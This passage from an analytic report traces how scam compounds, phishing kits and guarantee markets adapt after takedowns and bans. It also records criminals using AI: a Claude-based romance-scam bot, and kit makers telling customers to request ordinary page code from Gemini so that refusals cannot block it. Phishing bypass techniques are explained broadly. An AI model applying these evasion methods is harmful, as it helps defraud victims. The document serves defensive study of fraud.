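Three sets of OpenAI cases and an Associated Press investigation show how scam centres used AI after most of these interviews took place. Most of the differences between these sources are weak evidence of change, although they appear to show fast progress from translation to automation.

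OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) covers networks that were likely in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple jobs such as translation. One likely Cambodian operation sent text messages in bulk to American phone numbers, inviting people into WhatsApp groups about investing, and one of the messages happened to reach an OpenAI investigator. Anyone who joined a group saw about half a dozen people chatting, one posing as an "investment expert" and the rest as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had prepared the whole conversation in Chinese and translated it in a single block.

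The semi-automated romance scam in Indonesia that OpenAI reported as "Date Bait" in February 2026 posed as a dating agency. Paid social media ads aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot had each man choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram. Human workers took over there, using ChatGPT and more automated chat, and a "mentor" pressed him to pay for a series of tasks. The operation therefore automated first contact and part of the trust-building, but left the later payments to human workers.

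Its managers also tracked performance across a lead generation team, a reception team and a supervisor team. ChatGPT produced daily reports that listed each target's status, the staff assigned to him, and a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take from him at the end. The scammers' own messages suggest that they worked on hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

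A second Cambodian case from the same month, "False Witness", was more old-fashioned. The scammers posed as at least six law firms that recovered money for fraud victims, and charged for the service in advance. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate, but also to make fake bar association cards.

The Poipet network that OpenAI described in July 2026 ran its various scams at once, including some with fake gambling platforms. Its job advertisements offered "chatters" flights, meals and visas, so it was still recruiting people for work that Date Bait had partly automated.

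The sequence of three dated cases fails the five-part test, so it does not show that Cambodian scammers learned to automate and then to diversify. OpenAI does not identify the networks as the same group, and it chose which ones to publish. Mixing scams was not new in July, since OpenAI says it routinely sees groups move between scam types. No dated defence explains the differences either, and Date Bait may have built a chatbot because it was cheap and worked.

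A smaller change within the October case is much stronger evidence of adaptation to a defence. After WhatsApp banned the investment groups, the operators started generating messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. These messages would make no sense without the ban, and were meant to keep targets who might otherwise have realised the groups were a scam. OpenAI gives no exact dates, but the order is clear, the same operation was involved throughout, and it is hard to think of another explanation. The operators adapted by telling a new lie, which required no new technology. A test that checks only whether banned accounts come back would miss this kind of adaptation.

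OpenAI also reports that scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption and change some of their behaviour, probably to avoid detection. This general observation is useful because OpenAI watches many networks, but the company gives no counts or before-and-after records.

Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), from a joint investigation with the television programme FRONTLINE, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers had taken to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles, while supervisors walked about with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, so most of them can hardly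 have received more than an opening message.

"Everyone is a robot there," Koorimannil told the reporters. The software he used, built with American AI models, let one person handle many languages and conversations. It made a forced worker more productive, which is another reason a company might keep him. In Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, OpenAI says it banned three accounts based on information the reporters shared. The article doesn't cover what the account owners did next.

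The software itself contains some evidence of adaptation. Di Girolamo found that one program in the suite offered to move data permanently out of banned accounts. Nobody needs this unless they expect bans, so its purpose is fairly clear. The choice of models that CloudSeven offers is weaker evidence. It would help a user who lost access to one provider, but an honest company might also want to pick the best model for each job. It is not known when either feature appeared, so neither can be matched to a particular defence.

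007TG, which supplied the suite, shut down in December 2025 and blamed hackers. Di Girolamo thinks police scrutiny is another possible reason. Web pages that had advertised the suite then sent visitors to another tool, whose website Chinese authorities had already seized.

### After the raids

It is easier to date raids and count buildings than to track scam compounds' use of software and chatbots. In October 2025, Myanmar's military government raided KK Park and began to demolish it. The compound had become a symbol of the industry, but it was one of around 30 along the border with Thailand, as Kinetz (2025) pointed out that December.

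Some people from KK Park seem to have resumed work quickly. The Associated Press's *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* describes location data that advertising companies collect from phones and other devices. In these data, the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking charity, found that some devices active in KK Park shortly before the raids were active at a new site near Hpakalu in January 2026. The move took about three months at most, and possibly much less, since the data cover only certain periods.

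This case passes most of the test for adaptation. The raid has a date, the same devices appear before and after it, and a new site replaces exactly what the raid destroyed. But the devices may have moved without the company that used them. A worker may have sold a phone or taken it to a new employer, and the charity does not say how many devices were involved. Its finding is strong evidence that some people from KK Park went to Hpakalu, but weaker evidence that a whole operation did.

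The same charity used satellite images to identify 25 new compounds in Myanmar after the crackdown, many of them far from the Thai border, and the reporters checked the images. The charity's methodology counts sites that had "grown significantly" as new. It also gives no building rate for the months before October 2025, so some of the 25 might have been built even without the raids.

The scammers also got back online. Starlink, the satellite internet service, said in autumn 2025 that it had cut off 2,500 kits near scam compounds. Between March and the end of May 2026, at least 13 of the 25 new sites had devices using Starlink. The company's action may still have cost the scammers money and delayed them. The data are only a sample and don't include counts of working kits before and after the cutoff, so they can't show how much of the original connection had returned.

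In November 2025, American prosecutors tried a wider approach by setting up a Scam Center Strike Force. According to FOX LA's *How US tech is being used globally to scam Americans of billions*, the strike force worked with Meta, Google, SpaceX and others in May 2026 to disrupt more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, malicious internet traffic and other infrastructure, and to seize satellite terminals. The device data end on 1 June, too soon to show how the compounds responded.

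Cambodia's best-known enforcement action was the extradition of Chen Zhi, an accused scam boss, to China, which it had completed by early January 2026. OpenAI's Poipet case shows that at least one Cambodian network was operating in 2026, though that network has no known connection to Chen.

In November 2026 the Financial Action Task Force said enforcement pressure had driven scammers to smaller sites. It also found them in hotels and on leased office floors, some posing as outsourcing or marketing firms, according to Deccan Chronicle.

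The 25 new compounds in Myanmar are some evidence against a general move to smaller sites. Perhaps groups protected by an armed militia rebuilt in remote areas while others split up. Part of the change could also come from which sites survived, if police closed large compounds and left small flats alone. The range of centres that Amerhauser and Goodwin mapped in March, across four regions of the world, shows that scammers had smaller models to copy before late 2026, but it doesn't show how many compounds copied them. To tell whether groups split up or small sites simply survived, investigators would need to follow staff or money from a closed compound into a flat, as was done with device data for Hpakalu.

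If compounds really are breaking up, tricks should spread less easily from worker to worker, because fewer of them sit together. But a manager with remote monitoring software can watch screens in ten flats almost as easily as in one hall, and a playbook is easy to share. Dispersal also creates records, because people who no longer share a building have to send each other instructions. Investigators who seize the computers in one flat might find the playbook used in all ten.

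Whether a scam company can recover from a raid depends largely on whom the police catch. In the division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, about 260 people chatted with targets, while the other 40 or so held most of what the company had learned. Freeing the 260 is worthwhile in itself, since many are captives. But if the 40 escape with the scripts and the money, they can train a new workforce in weeks. For that reason, the task force's advice, as Muncaster summarises it, to concentrate on leaders, recruiters and suppliers rather than on buildings makes sense.

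## Tracing how fraud-as-a-service markets spread workarounds

A scam company that loses its most experienced people can buy much of their expertise from fraud-as-a-service suppliers. This trade is easier to trace than training inside a compound, because sellers advertise and anyone can inspect payments on a public blockchain.

### What suppliers sell

A phishing kit is ready-made software for building fake websites and collecting what victims type into them. The Hacker News (2026) describes a kit called Outsider, whose makers Google sued in June 2026. One group wrote the software and more than 290 templates that imitate real sites. Other groups supplied lists of targets, provided bulk-texting tools, turned stolen card details into money, or recruited members on the messaging app Telegram. Customers paid $88 a week or $200 a month through an automated ordering bot. Microsoft reports that Tycoon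 2FA, a kit that gets past two-factor login checks, started at $120 for ten days.

Scammers also need accounts to send messages from. *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) describes YAM Store, which sold hijacked or fraudulently opened accounts with Microsoft, Google and other providers. Buyers could choose accounts by age, subscription, and whether they belonged to a school or a non-profit, presumably because filters are less likely to flag an old school account than a new one.

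Guarantee markets sell much of the rest. The two largest offer money laundering, stolen data, fake investment websites and AI deepfake tools, according to a Wired article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Telegram Hosting World’s Largest Darknet Market*.

Someone who buys stolen accounts from a stranger can't go to court if the passwords don't work. Escrow reduces this risk because the market's operator holds the buyer's payment, made in USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar, and releases it only once the goods arrive. A seller with a long record of completed deals also risks that reputation by cheating. The buyer and seller can trade without knowing each other's names as long as they both trust the operator.

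### How a market changes the speed of adaptation

A supplier can go through the whole learning cycle once for all its customers, who would each have to do so themselves if they made their own tools.

Suppose a new filter blocks the phishing pages of 200 groups, and each group working alone has a 10% chance per month of finding a way round it. About 20 groups recover in the first month, and it takes more than six months for half of them to recover. If all 200 rent the same kit, only the kit's developer has to find a workaround, and the next update restores all of them at once. The developer is also likely to be more skilled than most of the customers. At Outsider's monthly price, 200 customers bring in $40,000 a month, enough to pay people to work on the kit full time. But if the developer fails or police shut down the kit, all 200 groups are stuck.

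Google's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026), a study of a dozen Chinese-language phishing services, describes several features that work in this way. Banks send customers one-time passcodes, so the kits show the scammer what the victim is typing in real time, and the scammer can use the code before it expires. Security companies scan the web for fake pages, so a service called YY Lai Yu put a screen in front of its pages that a human visitor had to click. Scammers could use both features without understanding the defences they were built to get around.

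The kits' move from ordinary text messages to iMessage and RCS, a newer messaging standard, is less clear evidence of adaptation. Encryption on these services hides links from phone companies' filters, but read receipts and typing indicators also make a scam more convincing, so scammers might have moved even if the filters didn't exist.

Suppliers also spread local knowledge. YY Lai Yu offered more than 400 templates, many for Japan, including one about a winter electricity subsidy. A buyer who has never heard of the subsidy can use it as a lure the same day. An attacker's lack of skill is therefore not very reassuring to anyone testing a safeguard, since the attacker can pay $88 to use a specialist's work for a week.

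Workarounds can also spread beyond a kit's paying customers. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) compares the trade to open-source software, because users copy and modify code, and features move from one kit to another. After a takedown, those copies may keep working without the original supplier.

Still, defenders can target the suppliers that fraud operations share. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the security firm Silent Push found that two companies, Tencent and Alibaba, hosted most of the phishing sites made with a group of Chinese kits. A security researcher quoted in the article suggests that a court judgment against a kit's makers could help Google press both companies to remove the sites.

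Buyers' trust is another target. The FBI used Outsider's ordering bot to obtain information about the kit's customers, so anyone who finds a similar bot now has reason to wonder whether investigators are reading the orders.

### AI tools for other criminals

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes three AI-powered services for criminals. One was a Telegram bot, marketed for romance scams, with over 10,000 monthly users. It offered several AI models, advertised Claude as the one with "high EQ" (emotional intelligence), and wrote replies for different stages of a scam. Other models improved the profile pictures. The bot supported scams against people in the United States, Japan and Korea, though its channels were mostly in Chinese.

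Anthropic also found a Spanish-speaking operator who used its programming tool, Claude Code, to maintain an invite-only store that checked and resold stolen payment cards. The store spread its checks over three outside services, switched automatically when one stopped working, and paced the checks to avoid detection. The operator had prepared a workaround before anyone blocked the store, and customers benefited without having to know about it. The remaining case was a service selling synthetic identities, which are invented people usually built from a mix of real and false details. Anthropic establishes that the service was running but gives almost no detail about how it worked.

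The bot's 10,000 users are good evidence of demand but not that its replies fooled anyone, and Anthropic reports no victims or losses from it. Gressel and colleagues' experiment, in which an AI agent won more trust than human partners did, makes it plausible that such a bot could work. But they tested their own agent under their own conditions, and a bot's customers may use it badly.

The evidence is better for AI that builds fake websites, because investigators can look at the sites. The Darcula kit lets a customer enter the address of a real website and get a copy of it. Google found that each page comes out different, which makes the pages harder to catch by matching them against known fakes. The security company CrowdStrike found that Tycoon's sites used AI-generated decoy pages to keep certain visitors away from the real phishing page.

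According to Google's complaint, Outsider's makers told customers how to get ordinary web code from Google's Gemini and other AI tools, so they did not need to build a criminal AI model. Customers asked for a "gift redemption page" and then pasted the code into the kit, which made the code fraudulent. Refusals can hardly prevent this workaround, because many honest shops want the same page.

Advertisements alone are much weaker evidence, as the seller of fake Claude access showed. A listing for a face-swapping tool is little evidence that the tool works until someone tests it against a real identity check. On this evidence, AI for building phishing pages clearly works, AI for writing a scammer's replies probably does, and the quality of the face-swapping tools on sale is uncertain.

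The romance bot's users depended on its operator, who in turn depended on AI developers. A developer that banned the operator would have affected thousands of scammers at once, but because the bot offered several models, they would probably have lost access to only one of them.

### Huione Guarantee, May 2025

Huione Guarantee was the largest guarantee market when Telegram shut it down. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* puts its size at $27 billion. Its owner, the Huione Group, had prepared for trouble. According to Lawfare, it launched its own dollar-linked cryptocurrency, which it claimed nobody could freeze, and bought 30% of a rival market, Tudou Guarantee. The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) dates that purchase to December 2024, five months before the shutdown.

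On 13 May 2025, Telegram removed thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels and usernames with help from Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency. Payments into the market fell almost to zero. ForkLog reports that the market, by then renamed Haowang Guarantee, used its last posts to send buyers and sellers to Tudou.

They moved to Tudou, which by 23 June had more than doubled its users and was taking in as much money as Huione had before the ban, according to Elliptic. Lawfare puts the rise in users at only 30%, perhaps because its article was written sooner after the ban. The market as a whole therefore regained its lost volume within six weeks.

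Another tracing firm's figures support this. TRM Labs' *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* tracked Huione Pay, the payment service that Tudou's vendors used to receive and store money. Huione Pay's volume rose by 50% after the ban, then settled about 10% above its old level. Telegram had also banned Xinbi Guarantee, another large market, but Xinbi soon returned to the app and its daily takings rose by 90%.

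This episode passes the five-part test for adaptation more easily than most. The ban has a date, the payment records cover the periods before and after it, and the closing market told its customers which market to use next. Ordinary growth at Tudou would not easily explain a doubling within six weeks of that announcement.

A later Elliptic analysis found that Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month, and that this trade was larger than ever. In January 2026 Tudou appeared to shut down, which The Hacker News links to recent police action. Tom Robinson of Elliptic told the site that Xinbi had recovered and grown, that a similar number of markets were still running, and that Telegram had stopped acting against them. If Robinson is right, the traders only had to outlast one round of enforcement to keep using Telegram, and never needed a workaround for its rules.

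These payment figures cover everything that passes through wallets the analysts have linked to a market, including laundering and unrelated trades such as surrogacy, so they can't show how many face-swapping tools or phishing kits changed hands. The same dollar may also be counted more than once as it passes through several vendors. Analysts need time to find a market's new wallets, so their first estimates after a ban will tend to understate the recovery.

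Chainalysis, another tracing firm, has seen similar results in older cases. Lawfare quotes its view that action against darknet markets such as Hydra led to "dispersion, but not total disappearance". Huione's traders initially dispersed less because the owner had already chosen their next market.

### Lighthouse, November 2025

Lighthouse was a phishing kit behind many of the fake texts about road tolls and parcels that Americans received. The Hacker News reports over a million victims in 120 countries. The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini* cites an allegation that the kit compromised between 15 million and 100 million payment cards in the United States alone. That range is too wide to be much use as a baseline for measuring change.

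Google sued the people behind the Lighthouse kit on Wednesday 12 November 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by Thursday a notice to customers on Telegram read "our cloud server has been blocked due to malicious complaints". Google says a temporary restraining order shut down the kit within hours. Two other organisations that tracked the group saw signs of at least a disruption, according to CyberScoop.

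The evidence therefore establishes the immediate effect fairly well, but not the effect months later. By the following May, Google was describing a dozen mature Chinese-language services, though it did not say how many had grown since the lawsuit.

Lighthouse's customers may have moved to Outsider after Lighthouse shut down, but the published figures can't confirm it. Investigators found 9,000 fake websites and 1.59 million fraudulent web addresses linked to Outsider between 14 November 2025 and 14 April 2026, a period that starts the day after Google announced the shutdown. The published count has no earlier period to compare with, and Outsider was already in use, since the FBI's estimate of its thefts goes back to July 2023. It may have been producing addresses at the same rate, about 10,000 a day, in October 2025.

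The FBI may be able to settle the question because it holds information on Outsider's customers. If many of those customers also appear in Lighthouse's old Telegram channels and first paid for Outsider in late November, displacement would be the best explanation.

Estimates of the harm Outsider caused are also uncertain. The Hacker News reports one estimate of more than 100,000 victims and millions of dollars in losses, and an FBI estimate of 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses. The FBI's figures work out to about $500 per card, so it may well have multiplied the number of cards by a standard amount instead of adding up actual losses.

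In June 2026 the FBI and its partners acted against Outsider too. They seized domains, an online shop and about $100,000 in USDT, and redirected thousands of phishing addresses to an FBI page. The ordering bot soon stopped working. Losing the bot probably harmed Outsider more than losing the money, which equals the price of about 500 monthly licences.

### Tycoon 2FA, March 2026

The phishing kit Tycoon 2FA bypassed two-factor authentication, a widely recommended defence against phishing that requires something more than a password to log in. The kit sat between the victim and the real login page, passed on the password and the extra code, then copied the session token, the data that keeps a user logged in. The scammer could use the token to enter the account without facing either check. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) explains that the kit's makers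 added this ability as two-factor checks made ordinary phishing harder, so customers who knew nothing about tokens got a workaround with their subscription.

On 4 March 2026, Europol announced a joint operation against the kit. Several companies and police from six countries seized 330 domains. Cloudflare removed programs on its network that had sent security researchers to harmless sites while real targets saw the phishing page. No arrests were reported in the following weeks.

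Security companies then published different accounts of the operation's effect. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* found that activity was 75% below its earlier level on 4 and 5 March and then returned to normal. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), published in July, found a fall of 92%. Most of the disagreement comes from the companies measuring at different times, though their interests also differ. Microsoft led the operation and has an interest in its success, while CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks that continue.

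The table shows monthly counts from Microsoft and Okta. Microsoft's March and April counts are calculated from the percentage changes it published. Okta's February figure covers the month before the takedown, and its March figure covers the weeks after it.

| Month | Tycoon messages, Microsoft | Tycoon phishing attempts, Okta |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15.1 million (average, July to December) | 11,199 |
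| February 2026 | 8.9 million | 885 |
| March 2026 | 7.6 million | 1,470 |
| April 2026 | 5.9 million | 631 |
| May 2026 | 1.5 million | – |
| June 2026 | 1.2 million | – |

In March, even Microsoft's count had dropped by only 15%, and Okta's had gone up. A reasonable observer at the end of that month would have called the Tycoon takedown a failure, but the large fall came in May. Huione's closure, by contrast, looked like a success at first. A single check a few weeks after a takedown can therefore be wrong in either direction.

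Okta saw the kit's operators using new hosting companies within one to two days, which is the adaptation lag to a first working replacement. Before the takedown, most attacks came from three networks; afterwards, only one of those remained in use and four new ones appeared. From late March, the operators also relied heavily on Russian .ru addresses after losing Cloudflare's protection. Both changes replaced things the takedown had removed, so they are strong evidence of adaptation. CrowdStrike's evidence of new infrastructure is weaker. It suggests that the operators acquired eight login addresses after the disruption, but CrowdStrike's own list dates five of them to 1 and 2 March, before the announcement.

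Finding new hosts was not enough to restore Tycoon's business, but the 92% figure overstates the takedown's effect. Microsoft measured the fall from the average for late 2025, and Tycoon had already lost about 40% of that volume by February. From February to June, the fall was 87%. Okta's data give more reason to doubt the takedown's effect, because its count also fell by 92% between July 2025 and the month before the takedown. Microsoft suggests that part of the winter decline came from the holidays and from its disruption of RedVDS, a service that many Tycoon customers used to send their emails.

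It is also unclear where the customers went. Barracuda saw more attacks from rival kits, including Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy. Its figures, reported by SecurityWeek, show that combined attacks from the four leading kits rose from roughly 20 million to over 23 million after the disruption. Microsoft, by contrast, found that customers had not moved to replacements on a scale close to the old one.

Microsoft's counts of phishing pages hidden behind a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out automated scanners, allow a rough check of whether Tycoon's customers moved to rivals. Such attacks fell from nearly 12 million in March to 2.2 million in June, while Tycoon's share fell from 41% to 12%. Attacks from other sources therefore fell by more than 70%, from about 7 million to just under 2 million. If Tycoon's customers had moved in large numbers to rivals that used the same technique, attacks from those sources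 should have risen, so the drop supports Microsoft's view for that technique. It also weakens the case for crediting the takedown with the whole decline, because kits that the police had left alone lost most of their volume too. Barracuda's figures, from mid-April, may reflect the unusually busy month of March.

Some customers probably switched instead to device-code phishing, in which a scammer persuades someone to use a company's real login page to approve a login for a device the scammer controls. Okta found strong similarities between old Tycoon campaigns and recent device-code ones. Barracuda found a device-code campaign whose code still contained Tycoon's odd motivational comments, all beginning with the word "success". This shows that parts of the kit outlasted the Tycoon brand, but it doesn't prove that the same customers were involved, because anyone could have copied the code.

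The November edition of Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* reports only about 21,000 Tycoon messages in July, 98% fewer than in June. Tycoon may have closed, or its remaining users may have changed the code enough that Microsoft's detectors no longer recognised it as Tycoon. Barracuda warns of this problem for any detection tied to a particular kit.

The same report counts nearly 3 billion phishing emails of all kinds in September 2026, 41% more than in August. Even in February, Tycoon accounted for well under 1% of a total that size, so the total would hardly have changed if all its customers had quit. The increase is therefore not evidence that they came back.

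### Hitting several suppliers at once

Customers also switch suppliers without being forced to. Greig reports that users of CoGUI, a kit aimed largely at Japan, had begun moving to another kit, Iron Man, by the middle of 2026, months before Microsoft acted against either. Iron Man had over 2,300 ready-made pages and was quick to set up. If Microsoft had closed CoGUI in June, much of this movement might have been mistaken for a response to the takedown.

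In October 2026, Microsoft acted against both kits and YAM Store together, with a US court order and help from Japan's police. It seized domains and disabled more than 20,000 accounts connected to the store. Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) treats the kit operators and the marketplace as parts of one ecosystem, and Greig reports similarities in their infrastructure that suggest close collaboration or common developers. Closing only one kit might therefore have sent its customers to another business involving the same people, much as Huione's traders moved to Tudou.

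The three platforms had enabled more than 750 million messages to Microsoft's customers since January, or roughly 80 million a month, five times Tycoon's average in late 2025. Microsoft's July finding that no single service had replaced Tycoon at a comparable scale can still be right, because these platforms mostly served a different kind of fraud. But a reader could easily take the finding to mean that no other supplier was as large.

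A joint action of this kind forces customers to replace their kit and their accounts in the same month. Arrests can add to the disruption, because a developer in custody can't release an update. In September, Microsoft took down EvilTokens, an AI-powered platform that sold device-code phishing, and British police arrested the people allegedly behind it. Message counts for the last three months of 2026 should give a first indication of whether the effects of these broader actions last longer than those of the action against Huione, provided Microsoft publishes counts by technique as well as by kit name.

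## Following impersonation campaigns through successive defences

Taking down a phishing kit disrupts many scams at once. Seeing how a single scam, such as the text message about an unpaid road toll, changes over time requires following it through one defence after another. Impersonation campaigns suit this method because the impersonated agency or company often publishes dated warnings.

### How to build a timeline

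An investigator first has to decide what makes two messages part of the same campaign. The target list, the script and the infrastructure (phone numbers, accounts and websites) can all identify a campaign, but any of them may change, so it is safer to rely on at least two. A campaign tracked only by its wording will seem to end when the scammers rewrite their message, while tracking only by web hosting will make dozens of unrelated groups that rent the same kit look like one.

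The investigator then lists the defences by date and applies the five-part test to each. The reach of each defence matters. A spam filter stops a message whatever the recipient knows, so the sender soon has a reason to change something. A public warning works only on people who read and remember it. If few targets see it, the scammers lose almost nothing and can carry on as before, so they may continue a campaign unchanged without having learned anything.

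Each change also needs two dates, one for when it happened and one for when somebody published it.

### Senior American officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials. After building some rapport, the impersonators sometimes sent a malicious link that supposedly led to another messaging platform.

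The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (December 2025) describes a more elaborate approach. The impersonators claimed to be from the White House, the Cabinet, Congress or a state government, and wrote to officials' relatives and acquaintances as well. Almost immediately they asked the target to move to an encrypted app such as Signal. There they discussed trade policy, or told the target that a company was considering them for its board. Eventually they asked for a passport copy, a wire transfer, an authentication code or an introduction to another person.

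The notices are poor evidence that the May warning made the impersonators stop using links and turn to slower, more personal persuasion. In December the FBI moved the start of the activity from April 2025 back to 2023, as CyberScoop pointed out, so much of the new detail may describe things that happened before May. The FBI also doesn't date the individual requests or establish that one group was responsible throughout.

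The new start date changes the assessment of the defence, because it means the impersonators had at least 16 months before the public warning, not about six weeks as the original dates suggested.

This campaign is best classed as one that persisted. The only dated defence in the notices is advice to the public, and the impersonators could keep finding people who had not heard it. The authentication code let them copy a victim's contact list, which gave them more people to approach and impersonate.

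National totals can't show whether the warnings helped. FedAgent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* reports that complaints to the FBI about government impersonation rose from 17,300 in 2024 to 32,500 in 2025. But that category covers every kind of government impostor, including overseas call centres that phone people at random.

In March, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) reported that Russian intelligence had gained access to thousands of messaging app accounts, many belonging to officials and journalists. The targets overlap with those of the 2025 campaign, but this campaign belongs on a separate timeline because the attackers posed as the apps' support staff and their purpose was espionage.

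The Russian campaign changed after the March notice. According to the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), published in June, the attackers began asking for backup recovery keys as well as codes and PINs. A stolen key still works if the victim takes the obvious step of opening a new account with the same phone number. It also unlocks old messages, which spies would want regardless of the notice. One lure mentioned an investigation with the US government into attacks on messaging accounts, so its writer had probably noticed the official warnings and decided to use them.

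The other campaign concerns the midterm elections. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, describes an FBI warning from October about scammers who imitate candidates with AI voices and images. They solicit fake donations, or offer shares in a "campaign pool" that supposedly pays out if the candidate wins. The cloned voices resemble those of the 2025 campaign, but the targets are ordinary voters and the script is different, so the shared tool is not enough to connect the two campaigns.

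### Toll and parcel texts

Many separate groups send texts about unpaid tolls and missed parcels, but the script stays the same. The sender poses as a familiar organisation, asks for a small payment and directs the victim to a page that collects card details. Defenders have tried several ways to stop people from reaching that page.

Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025), in *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, studied texts that customers of a large British mobile network had reported as suspicious between March and July 2024. All of them had got past the network's filter. The team identified 213,659 different scam texts, 78% of which contained no link.

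Agarwal and colleagues offer two explanations. Scammers may be giving up links, or the filter may be catching more of the texts that contain them. In the second case, the mix of delivered texts would change even though scammers had not adapted. Comparing the delivered texts with those the network blocked in the same months would help show which explanation is right.

The 78% is also less certain than it looks, because the team counted a text with a link as a scam only if at least one antivirus scanner had flagged the link. That left 123,428 reported texts with links in an "unknown" category. If all of those were scams, the share without links would be 50%.

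Parcel scammers still included links in 87% of their delivery texts, but some had found other ways to reach victims. The team found 875 email addresses that had sent delivery scams, which suggests that the messages went through Apple's iMessage and so avoided the filter. Other scammers used sender names that resembled a courier's, such as "evroi" for Evri.

Phone numbers were easy to replace because British shops sell SIM cards without checking identity. Half of the numbers known to have been used for delivery scams were still connected 29 days later, although they were not necessarily still sending scams.

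iMessage disables links in messages from unknown senders, but a link starts working if the recipient replies or saves the sender as a contact, according to MacRumors' *Phishing Attacks Use This Simple Trick to Defeat iPhone Message Security* (2025). Scammers therefore began asking people to reply "Y" and reopen the message.

Telling victims to reply to a text, then close and reopen it, is one of the clearest adaptations in any fraud campaign. The request for a reply could have another purpose, since a reply shows the scammer that somebody reads messages on that number. But scammers would have no reason to tell victims to close and reopen the text unless the link in it didn't work at first.

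The start of the workaround is harder to date. Malwarebytes' *iMessage text gets recipient to disable phishing protection* (2025), published on 13 January, says that users had been posting examples for months. In *Social Engineering to Disable iMessage Protections* (2025), published on 17 January, Schneier described seeing the trick once and then "again and again", and said he had read an article that dated the trick's popularity to the previous summer. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Advisory on Phishing Texts Targeting Apple iMessage Users* (2025) on 21 January.

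If the article was right, the trick went from popular with some scammers to common enough for a government warning in roughly five to seven months. How long scammers took to adapt is unknown, because none of these accounts includes the date Apple began disabling links.

Schneier concluded that everyone had adopted the trick, but people would also have seen it everywhere if the groups already using it had started sending far more texts. In the same week, Krebs on Security reported a surge in toll texts across the United States, which researchers connected to new features in a popular phishing kit. The surge itself looks like the result of improvements to the kit, not a response to a defence.

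**Warnings about links.** By March 2026 some toll scammers had stopped sending visible links. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Warns Residents of New Toll Road Scam* (2026) describes a text that was a picture of a notice from a Detroit-area court. The notice told the recipient to attend a hearing or pay a penalty, and its QR code led to a fake state website.

Malwarebytes' *Traffic violation scams swap links for QR codes* (2026) attributes the change to the public's growing distrust of links. That may be part of the reason, but a picture also contains no text for a simple filter to read, and a phone cannot disable a QR code the way it disables a link. QR codes are awkward in a text message because the victim has to scan something on their own screen. Scammers are unlikely to have accepted that inconvenience without a reason. Evasion is a likely one, but we cannot tell which of the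 three defences they were evading.

It is easier to explain why the code first led to a CAPTCHA, which hinders automated scanners but does nothing to persuade the victim.

Official advice had not quite kept up. The Michigan notice lists shortened or scrambled links and spelling mistakes as warning signs, but the new text may have had neither. It also lists sender numbers with ten or more digits, which include every ordinary American phone number. Its other suggestion, to check with the court directly, works against both versions of the text.

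**Action against the kits.** Google's lawsuit disrupted the Lighthouse kit in November 2025. Three weeks later, Krebs on Security's *SMS Phishers Pivot to Points, Taxes, Fake Retailers* (2025) reported that the groups blamed for toll and parcel texts were offering mobile reward points and tax refunds, and promoting kits for building fake shops. The timing is weak evidence that they were responding to the lawsuit, because changing the story in a text would not restore a blocked server, and fake shops are an obvious choice just before Christmas.

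The campaign also continued after the action against the Outsider kit in June 2026. Three weeks after the authorities announced the takedown, the security company Group-IB received a text impersonating Singapore's Land Transport Authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* reports that Group-IB's researchers identified more than 100,000 Outsider pages between December 2025 and May 2026, then over 700 new ones within a month of the takedown.

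The headline is accurate but misleading. The earlier figure is about 17,000 pages a month, so 700 would be a fall of around 96%. The later count may be less complete, since researchers need time to find pages on new infrastructure. Even so, the takedown appears to have severely disrupted the operation in the first month.

Complaints from the public are a weaker measure. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* reports that in two weeks of May 2026, Outsider's users sent 2.5 million messages to Android phones and Android users flagged 55,000, or about one for every 45 messages. A drop in complaints could mean fewer scam texts, or that people had grown tired of reporting them.

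### Lawyers and officials who offer to recover lost money

Recovery scammers approach people who have already lost money to fraud and charge them to get it back. OpenAI's "False Witness" case, the Cambodian network with at least six fake law firms, is an example. The target list identifies these scams. In August 2025 the FBI noted that some fake lawyers knew the exact dates and amounts of a victim's earlier payments. They had either bought that information from the original scammers or run the original scam themselves.

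According to the FBI, victims of cryptocurrency scams reported losing another $9.9 million to fake law firms in the year to February 2024. Other scammers claimed to work for the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI unit that takes fraud reports. The FBI (2025) received more than 100 complaints about them between December 2023 and February 2025. In one variant, scammers with fake female profiles joined support groups for fraud victims, posed as victims, and referred members to a "Chief Director" of IC3 for help. The FBI (2025) later also warned about copies of IC3's website.

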